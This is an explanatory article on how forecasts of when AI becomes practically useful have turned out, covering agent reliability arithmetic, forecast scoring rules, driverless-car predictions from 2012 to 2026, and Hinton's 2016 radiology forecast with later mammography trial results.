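# How Forecasts of When AI Becomes Practically Useful Have Turned Out

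## What these forecasts claim and how they are checked

An AI forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence will do and by when. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and hobbyists have predicted when cars will drive themselves, when radiology will stop being a human job, when software will do office work by itself and when machines will write most computer code. Students avoid specialties, ministries draft laws and investors pay for data centres because of these predictions. Enough of the predicted dates have now passed to compare the forecasts with what happened, but doing so requires knowing what each forecast claimed and having a rule for grading it.

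### Four claims in one sentence

"AI will be able to do X by 2028" can mean at least four things. It can mean that some system will reach a given score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It can mean that X will be feasible, so that someone could build a system that does the task, whether or not anyone builds or uses it. A stronger claim is that AI will be practically useful for X, so that people who have the choice use it for real work because it saves time or money even after they count the checking and correcting. The statement can also be about adoption, which is the share of people, firms or tasks for which a system is actually in use.

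Forecasters can name different years for when AI becomes useful for a job and all claim to have been right, as an invented example with four such years shows. Suppose a clerk at a building-supplies wholesaler matches supplier invoices with purchase orders and delivery notes, queries the mismatches and enters the rest in the accounts. In 2025, a rich laboratory could build a system to do the whole job, but none sees a reason to, so nobody notices that it is feasible. In 2026, a model scores 96% on a public benchmark of 500 scanned invoices. The clerk doesn't find such a system worth using until 2028, because real delivery notes go missing and the benchmark had none missing. By 2033, half of all wholesalers use one.

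No one can observe the feasibility date, because it depends on what a laboratory could have done. Surveys still often ask for it. Katja Grace and her co-organisers told the machine-learning researchers who answered AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) to "think feasibility, not adoption", and they defined a narrow task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year if it chose.

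In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between a capability existing, being deployed and affecting society. Language models drafted the RAND report and researchers checked it. It notes that computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. A forecast of human-level AI by 2030 and a forecast of no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be correct. The length of the gap between a capability and its effects is uncertain. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first installations, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

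Their scheme has no separate category for usefulness, which is a weakness because usefulness and adoption can each occur without the other. A firm can raise adoption by buying licences for everyone and rewarding staff for logging in, without saving anyone time. Another firm can ban a tool that its clerks would find useful.

Usefulness also depends on work that a benchmark leaves out, such as checking results and fixing errors. Suppose the clerk needs six minutes to handle an invoice by hand. With the system, she spends four minutes checking each result and another ten fixing each error she finds. If 25% of the invoices come out wrong, the average is 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.5 minutes, which is slower than working by hand. At 15% wrong, the average is 5.5 minutes, so the system saves her a little time. She could instead check only one invoice in ten, which takes an average of 0.4 minutes per invoice,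 but then errors slip through, and each one takes an hour of correspondence with a supplier. The average would then be 9.4 minutes at a 15% error rate and 1.6 minutes at 2%. Spot checks take less time than full checks once the error rate falls below about 7%. Below that rate, each further percentage point of accuracy saves her six times as much time as it did with full checks.

### When use changes suddenly

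A capability inflection point is a short period in which a small gain in measured ability makes a large new class of tasks worth handing to AI. Evidence for one comes mainly from how people use a system; a product launch or a record score is weak evidence.

At an inflection point in practical usefulness, people should be using the system by choice while the old way is still available. They should be checking less of its output than before without more errors reaching customers, since less checking on its own could just be carelessness. They should also be handing over kinds of work they previously kept. For example, a clerk who let the system match invoices now also lets it write to suppliers about the mismatches. If use falls back once the free trial ends or the curiosity wears off, there was no inflection point. Some programmers reported this sort of change at the end of 2025 in coding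 agents (an AI agent carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor, with little human input between steps). It takes months to see whether a change lasts, so nobody can be sure of an inflection point while it is under way.

Steady progress on single steps can sharply raise an agent's success rate on long tasks, because one error can make the whole task fail. Suppose a task has *n* steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what came before. It completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. For a 20-step task, that is 36% when the agent is 95% reliable per step and 82% when it is 99% reliable. A test of single steps would show a gain of four percentage points, while someone who hands over the whole task would see the success rate more than double.

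The formula can be rearranged to give the length of task the agent completes at a chosen success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because small gains in *p* when it is already close to 1 greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

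| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Most steps at 50% success | Most steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6 | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 13 | 4 |
| 99% | 82% | 68 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 | 223 |

Success rates multiply across the steps of a task, but this makes use jump only if many tasks are about equally difficult. Suppose staff hand over a task once the agent finishes it three times out of four. If every task has about 20 steps, a rise in reliability from 98% to 99% per step lifts success from 67% to 82%, and staff hand over all their tasks at once. If the tasks range from 5 steps to 100, the same rise raises the longest task they hand over from 14 steps to 28, and use grows moderately. Forecasters seldom know how difficulty varies across the tasks in an office or a trade.

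Forecasters also seldom know the reliability precisely enough. To finish a 20-step task 75% of the time, an agent needs about 98.6% reliability per step. A test of 500 single steps measures that rate to within about one percentage point, a range in which the agent's chance of finishing the task runs from 62% to 92%. So even a forecaster who had the trend in step reliability exactly right could not determine the date of the change from the test results.

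### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The formula assumes that steps are equally hard, that they fail independently and that one mistake makes the whole task fail. None of these assumptions holds for real agents, and the resulting errors can make the formula's estimates too high or too low.

A language model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, then showed them one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but accuracy on individual turns dropped as the runs went on. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did later. Models that reason at length before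 answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment is better evidence that errors are not always independent than of how strongly they are linked in current models.

Agents also repair mistakes. If an agent catches and fully undoes half of its errors, 95% reliability per step is effectively 97.5%, and the 20-step task succeeds 60% of the time instead of 36%. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a repair rate of roughly half in *When to Intervene?*. They marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents working on desktop and web tasks, and the agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The rate varied considerably. In the set of web tasks, all done by one model, the agent corrected 66 of 201 errors.

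Other experiments are much less encouraging. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark from a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, agents resume work from a point where an earlier agent made a real error. The best model recovered in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with guidance on the repair. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents that operate a computer took over from their own failed runs. They recognised the inherited error at most 44% of the time, and most runs failed even after the agent had recognised it.

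Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Duan and colleagues included every slip, even those the next screenshot makes obvious, such as text typed into the wrong box on a travel site. The takeover experiment started from errors that had already ruined a run. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, is consistent with this explanation: most agents eventually got past explicit error messages, but they dropped details and final steps when no message prompted them. The findings of Wang, Wen and colleagues in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) are also consistent with it. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. They looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how often agents use such evidence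 in runs that succeed. Repair therefore probably helps more with errors that show up quickly, such as code that will not run, than with errors like an invoice booked to the wrong account.

Data on whole tasks might show which tendency is stronger. METR, a research organisation, records how long skilled people take to do a task and then gives the same task to AI systems. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results well. If the risk is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord abandoned this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis let the risk vary during a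 task and estimated that it fell as the task went on for every AI model.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that curves of this kind cannot show what happens inside a task. For example, if half of all tasks have a constant 1% risk of failure per step and the other half a constant 10%, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have already failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, even though the risk on each task has not changed. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Under assumptions that the data cannot verify, Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs gives evidence against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models in the older data set. In the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

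This matters for judging when AI becomes useful because much paid work needs a success rate well above 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR report that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, they would be about three times shorter. There is very little evidence about 99% success. Ord compares two curves that fit METR's data about equally well and finds that their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

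### How people arrive at a date

Forecasters reach their dates in several ways, and the way tends to fix which of the four claims they end up making.

- Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and continues it. It gives a date for the quantity on the curve, usually a score or a length of task, and someone still has to argue from there to usefulness.
- An expert survey asks researchers for dates or probabilities. They know the technology, but their answers can move by decades with the wording of the question.
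- In a forecasting contest, many people put probabilities on questions with written rules, and a scoring formula ranks them. Sarma and colleagues credit such platforms with a good record on short, well-specified questions and doubt that it carries over to distant ones.
- A detailed scenario tells a dated story of how events will unfold. Readers can check it point by point, though every added detail makes the story as a whole less likely to come true.
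- An executive's public statement may rest on unreleased work that outsiders cannot see. The speaker also has products to sell and investors to keep, and rarely attaches a probability.

### Grading a forecast

Resolution is the ruling, under rules stated beforehand, on whether a forecast came true or what value a forecast quantity took. The question "Will AI handle invoices by the end of 2028?" is too vague to resolve. A resolvable version would ask whether at least 20% of the wholesalers in a named survey will report by 31 December 2028 that software approves supplier invoices without a person looking at each one, provided somebody runs the survey. Even carefully written questions can be hard to resolve. In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously, while some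 of the others ran for more than six years and were not yet due (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule compares the stated probability with the outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gave 90% to a record score on the invoice benchmark, 60% to a complete product on sale and 20% to use by a fifth of wholesalers, and only the record score happened. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and their mean is about 0.14. Lower is better, and someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The commonly used version runs from 0 to 1, but the original 1950 version ran from 0 to 2, according to LessWrong's *scoring rules* page, so it helps to check which one a published figure uses.

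The logarithmic score depends only on the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to what happened. Measured in bits relative to a coin flip, it is 1 + log₂ *p*, so a 50% forecast scores zero and a correct forecast made with certainty scores one. The forecaster above gave 90%, 40% and 80% to the three actual outcomes and scored 0.85, −0.32 and 0.68 bits, an average of 0.40. The "Baseline" score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is the logarithmic score times 100.

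Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. Scoring them by the probability they gave to the right answer would instead reward exaggeration. Metaculus shows this with a forecast of whether a fair die will show a six. Under that rule, someone who says 5% averages 0.80, while someone who gives the true chance of about 17% averages 0.72.

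The two proper scoring rules, Brier and logarithmic, treat confident errors differently. A forecaster who says 90% and is wrong gets a Brier penalty of 0.81, only slightly less than the 0.98 for one who says 99%. Under the logarithmic score, the same two errors get penalties of 2.3 and 5.6 bits relative to a 50% forecast. A reader who thinks false certainty is especially harmful will prefer the logarithmic score. AI forecasters often express high confidence, so the choice of rule can change who scores best.

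Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Judging it takes many forecasts. If someone gives each of 20 events a 70% chance, the expected number that happen is 14, but anything from 10 to 18 is compatible with perfect calibration. A single dated prediction is almost no evidence of a forecaster's calibration. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but uninformative, for instance by giving the long-run average every time.

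Many AI forecasts give a single year, often a median, which means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before that date as after it. If someone gives a median of 2027 and the event happens in 2030, the forecast was not simply wrong, because the forecaster gave even odds that it would happen after 2027. Headlines tend to omit the forecast's spread, such as the years by which the forecaster saw a 10% and a 90% chance, but readers need it to grade the forecast properly.

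### Forecasts that resist grading

Most predictions that people remember were not written to be scored. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. The wording was often too imprecise to judge, and even when it was precise, the information needed to check the forecast could be hard to find. Forecasters rarely stated their confidence as a number, and there was usually no simple baseline to show whether the question had been easy.

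Forecasts that say something "may" happen are hard to check because they don't give a probability. "AI may replace invoice clerks by 2028" could mean a 5% chance or a 95% chance. If the clerks are still at work in 2029, a forecaster who meant 5% gets a good Brier score of 0.0025, and one who meant 95% gets a bad score of 0.90. Readers tend to hear a prediction, but the forecaster can fairly say afterwards that it was only a possibility. Grading the statement requires guessing the probability the forecaster had in mind, and the grade then depends mostly on that guess.

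A subtler problem arises when forecasters choose their own measures. Suppose the maker of the invoice software predicts that AI will "process 90% of invoices" within a year and later announces that it does. If "process" means that software read the scan before the clerk did everything else, the announcement may be accurate even though the clerk's day is unchanged. A company that makes the forecast, picks the measure, holds the data and publishes the result has several chances to find a version in which it was right, even if everyone there is honest. A successful forecast deserves more weight if its measure was fixed in advance and outsiders could check it.

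Which forecasts people still talk about also affects how accurate forecasters seem. In a study of past AI predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) considered the common view that the field has a history of repeated over-hype, and asked whether that should change how people judge forecasts now. This is hard to judge partly because confident predictions that failed make good stories, while correct ones soon seem obvious. Suppose that 50 out of 100 forecasts came true, and that people are ten times as likely to retell a failure. They will remember ten failures for every success, even though the forecasters were right half the time. Selection can also make forecasters seem more accurate than they were, since people who were right like to remind others of it.

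Famous forecasts, such as those about driverless cars or AI replacing radiologists, are not a random sample, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of how often AI forecasts fail. They are more useful for showing how forecasts go wrong, whether about the technology, the step from feasible to useful, or the pace of adoption. Surveys and contests are less prone to this selection bias because their organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers, which keeps dull successes in the record. The organisers' choice of questions can still introduce bias.

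## Driverless cars, 2012 to 2026

The best-known AI forecasts that name a year are about driverless cars. Between 2012 and 2019, heads of technology and car companies predicted when people would ride in them, buy them or rent them out, and most of the years they named have passed.

In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on testing driverless cars, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said people could "count on one hand the number of years" before they would be able to experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reported from the same event that Brin expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade. These remarks set deadlines of 2017 and 2022, respectively. In 2015, reporters asked Chris Urmson, who directed Google's project, when people could buy a driverless car. He told them he had a 12-year-old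 son and said, "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license." Fortune (2015) noted that Californians can get a license at 16.

Two companies set dates for driverless cars in the summer of 2016. Ford said it planned to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle for ride sharing in 2021, in a press release that Electrek (2016) reprinted. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that the vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals. A month later John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that "a fully autonomous fleet of cars" would handle most of the company's rides by 2021, in an essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*. He expected driverless cars to handle all Lyft rides within ten years, according to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to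 handle most rides in 5 years* (2016).

At a Tesla investor event in April 2019, Elon Musk said, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" (CBS News, *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*). He promised a million self-driving Teslas by the middle of 2020 (Bloomberg News, *Musk*, 2019) and expected to sell cars without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021 (Allan, *Elon Musk plans robotaxis from Tesla by 2020*, 2019). He added a caveat, "Sometimes I am not on time" (The Next Web, *Elon Musk's roadmap for Tesla robo-taxis in 2020 is riddled with potholes*, 2019).

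Unlike most sceptics, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and founded Rethink Robotics, gave dates for his predictions. He published them on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every New Year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains that he estimated the speeds of research, hype and large-scale deployment separately because people often assume they are the same. The optimists revealed less about their methods. Zimmer listed stages, such as fixed routes in 2017 and low-speed driving on other routes in 2018, but Engadget noted that he didn't say how Lyft would complete them so quickly.

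| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | The public can experience driverless cars | 2017 or 2022 | Riders in San Francisco could by 2022 |
| Urmson, 2015 | His son will not need a driving licence | 2019 | Missed |
| Ford, 2016 | High-volume driverless vehicle for ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless, then all | 2021, 2026 | Missed both |
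| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas able to drive themselves | Mid-2020 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019 | Teslas on sale without steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | First invitations to buy in November 2026 |
| Musk, April 2025 | Paid driverless rides in Austin, then in several cities | June 2025, second half of 2026 | Austin service began with a safety monitor in each car; six metropolitan areas by October 2026 |
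| Musk, October 2025 | 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | Missed; he cut the target to about 60 in November |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Correct: five cities at the end of 2025 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Open; Waymo serves 15 |
| Brooks, 2018 | A driverless taxi service in one major city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | Not before 2032 | About eight years too late, unless remote helpers disqualify the service |

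### The services in late 2026

Google's project became Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026. The company's filings with California's regulator show about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

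Waymo does not disclose its fleet size. Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), total more than 3,600 cars, about twice the number Brooks cites for August 2025.

Passengers can still call a car with a driver in these cities, so half a million paid rides a week are good evidence that the service is practically useful to them. The rides are weaker evidence that the service is useful to Waymo, which has to pay for the cars, the depots and the support staff.

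Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without one until August 2026, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). By October, Tesla was operating in parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads, and every car in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver, according to *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (UA.News). Tesla's cars had covered nearly 2 million miles without supervision, while Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter alone.

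In November, however, Tesla had more driverless vehicles registered in Texas than Waymo, 1,507 to 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). But registered cars may not be carrying passengers, and Bloomberg estimated in September that Waymo's working fleet in Texas was only around 500 cars.

According to Brooks, Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city. In 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and shut it down in December 2024.

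### Why it took so long

Dmitri Dolgov, one of the leaders of Google's project, told Fortune (2016) that its engineers had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years and then spent most of their time on the last 10%. He gave construction zones, cyclists' hand signals and emergency vehicles as examples of what remained. Brin had mentioned construction zones in 2012, when the person at the wheel had to take over in them.

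Rare situations take so long to deal with because there are so many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and each comes up once in a million miles. A car then encounters one every 1,000 miles, but engineers who teach it to handle one kind remove only a thousandth of the problem. Brooks describes a case that few engineers would have listed. A delivery truck stood outside his house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its side. A Waymo car tried three times to squeeze past, and he held it off by walking toward it. He argues that a human driver would have understood the situation and turned around.

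A demonstration rarely reveals such failures. Google reported in early 2016 that its test cars had needed human help 341 times in 424,000 miles, or about once every 1,240 miles. At that rate, a car would complete a 20-mile demonstration without help 98% of the time. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, roughly the American average, would need help about ten times a year. A journalist or investor who took one smooth ride therefore learned almost nothing about whether the car was ready to operate without a driver.

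Companies partly got round this problem by letting cars request help from remote staff. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. If each case took five minutes, that would be 12 seconds of staff time per ride. On an average day, then, remote help takes much less labour than employing a driver.

But average days are a poor guide to how many helpers a company needs. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. The software could treat these as four-way stops, but it sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that staff answered late, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger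 left open.

Driverless services expand city by city because the cars rely on detailed maps, and because Waymo and its smaller rival Zoox first send cars with human drivers through new areas to collect data. Waymo's San Diego service opened in September 2026, covering about 50 square miles, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Permits add more delay. California did not approve Waymo's expansion across 18 counties until August 2026, some San Diego officials want more control over the cars, and Waymo still has no permission to pick up riders at Los Angeles airport. Progress can also reverse, as it did when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026.

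Cost also slows growth. The operator saves the driver's wage but must buy, clean, charge and repair the car, and in California Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter without a passenger. Waymo introduced a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, in May 2026. Tesla offers its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

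### How many miles show that a car is safe

Road deaths are so rare per mile that test drives cannot show whether a driverless car causes fewer of them than a human driver. Around 2010, American vehicles travelled about three trillion miles a year, according to Stanford CIS (2012), and the Rockefeller Foundation puts road deaths at 33,000 a year. Together, these figures give about one death per 91 million miles.

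If a driverless fleet has the human death rate of one per 91 million miles, its chance of covering *m* million miles without a death is e^(−*m*/91). This chance falls to 5% at 272 million miles, so a fleet must drive that far without a death before its owner can claim with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford Law School gave BBC News (2012) a similar figure of 300 million miles. At the time, Google's dozen cars had driven about 300,000 miles, roughly a thousandth of that distance, with people ready to take over.

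The required mileage rises quickly if anyone dies or if the true advantage is small. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 4.9 billion miles to have an even chance of passing the same 95% test. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43.

| What the fleet must show | Miles needed | Time at Waymo's late-2026 pace in California |
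|---|---|---|
| Safer than people, with no deaths | 272 million | 2 years |
| Safer than people, with one death | 431 million | 3 years |
| Safer than people, when the true gain is 20% | 4.9 billion | 37 years |

The calculation assumes that the miles are typical of human driving and that the software stays the same, but companies update it constantly. It shows that a company cannot finish proving its cars safe before launch, because only a large working fleet can drive enough miles. Regulators had to allow the cars on the road with weaker evidence, and a forecaster in 2012 or 2016 had no data to calculate when the cars would be safe enough.

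Minor crashes provide evidence much sooner. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. Stanford CIS's rough figure for American drivers in 2009 is one crashed vehicle per 160,000 miles, or 6.2 per million. The similarity means little, because the regulator counts any contact, however slight, and Waymo drives mostly in cities. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all claim to be safer than human drivers. In Los Angeles County, about 80% of the Waymo crashes reported in 2026 caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious one. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how human drivers would have done on the same streets.

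### Wrong, or only early

Optimists usually defend their forecasts by saying they were right about feasibility and early by a few years. That defence fits Brin well. The stricter version of his forecast took about ten years to come true instead of five, and the looser version came true on time. He also expected Google to work with carmakers rather than build its own cars, which is what Waymo did.

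The defence fits Urmson less well, because he was answering a question about buying a car. By late 2026, the closest thing to what he described was Tesla's plan to deliver a few Cybercabs to private owners in Texas. However, Waymo has let teenagers ride alone since 2025, starting in Phoenix, so a 16-year-old in an area it serves can now manage without a licence, as Urmson hoped.

Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was wrong about the hardware as well as the timing. In April 2019, Tesla had just started fitting its own chip, and Musk said that with the chip ready, the focus would be on software, as SiliconANGLE (2019) reported. Tesla has since told owners that HW3, the computer based on that chip, cannot support driving without supervision, so no software update would have turned those cars into robotaxis. His forecast of cars without steering wheels is better described as early, by about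 five years.

Ford correctly predicted that cars would drive themselves within limits and be used for ride-hailing before they were sold to the public, but it expected the technology too soon and was wrong about its own role. Brooks names only three companies that had put taxis without a crew on American roads by the end of 2025, and Ford isn't one of them.

Zimmer was very wrong about adoption. Lyft now books Waymo rides and looks after the cars in Nashville. Its finance chief said in November 2026 that robotaxis would take "a long time" to scale meaningfully (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*).

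It is hard to call any of these forecasts "early", because the meaning of "self-driving car" has changed. Brooks points out that the term used to mean a family car that went wherever its owner told it to, with no further human input, and now means a taxi that works inside a mapped area and can call a person for help. The optimists were a few years early if the new meaning is accepted, but a self-driving car in the old sense still doesn't exist.

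The sceptics made mistakes too. In January 2024, after the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* described the doubters as "ultimately validated". Waymo's weekly rides then grew tenfold in about two years.

Brooks concedes that by 2024 Waymo had a San Francisco service that "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out before 2032, but he does not fully count it because people help the cars remotely. This is a fair objection to the word "driverless", but every current service uses such helpers, so it also keeps nearly all of his dates from being counted as wrong. He wrote in January 2026 that cars were believed to get remote help every few miles. In the California data, cars stopped for help about once every 200 miles, although the data may leave out questions that staff answer while a car is moving. In the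 same scorecard, Brooks judged Tesla's car without a steering wheel to be years from realistic deployment, but the public was riding in it in Austin by September.

Brooks's record also benefits from his use of "no earlier than" forecasts. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so it stays correct even if the event never happens. The car executives of 2015, most of whom expected a commercial driverless car to be a decade or more away, had the same advantage and did better than nearly everyone in the table. Brooks's forecast about 50 cities will probably hold too, because Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 cities by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong.

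## Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. In the fullest version of the quote, on the website MRI Questions, he added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

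Both deadlines have passed. Driverless taxis reached the public several years late, but demand for radiologists has not dropped.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read the images from his advice to stop training people. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work. It made sense only if hospitals would use the software and then need fewer radiologists. The advice was at least consistent with his timeline, since specialist training in the United States often takes five or six years, and a doctor who started in 2017 would have finished just after his first deadline.

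### How well AI reads scans

AI beat radiologists on some narrow tests almost immediately. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

Results like this are often worse at other hospitals. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and developers tend to leave blurred or ambiguous images out of the training set. Many developers would not notice the problem. Among models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital.

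The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard practice or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

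| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20% in these cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly ruled out such a rise but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

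Screening with AI was more sensitive, finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 turned up in the two years after screening. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced in that time. Finding them early may have helped the women, or some of the cancers might never have caused harm. A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, favours the first interpretation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

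In the MASAI trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial's design could not have cut it by more than half, since one radiologist still read every mammogram. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same design would save no readings. The trial is strong evidence that software can replace a second reader, but Hinton predicted much more than that.

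Software on its own still misses many of the difficult cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which had got past the radiologists, the figure stayed at about 45%. Flagging nearly half of these is useful. Several rival systems have almost the same overall accuracy, and the researchers suggest that this level may be close to the limit for software working alone.

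General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have improved much faster. In September 2025, researchers published *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a test of 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right, while GPT-5, the best of five models, got about 30%. Within three months, Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored 57%, higher than trainee radiologists, according to the same team's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

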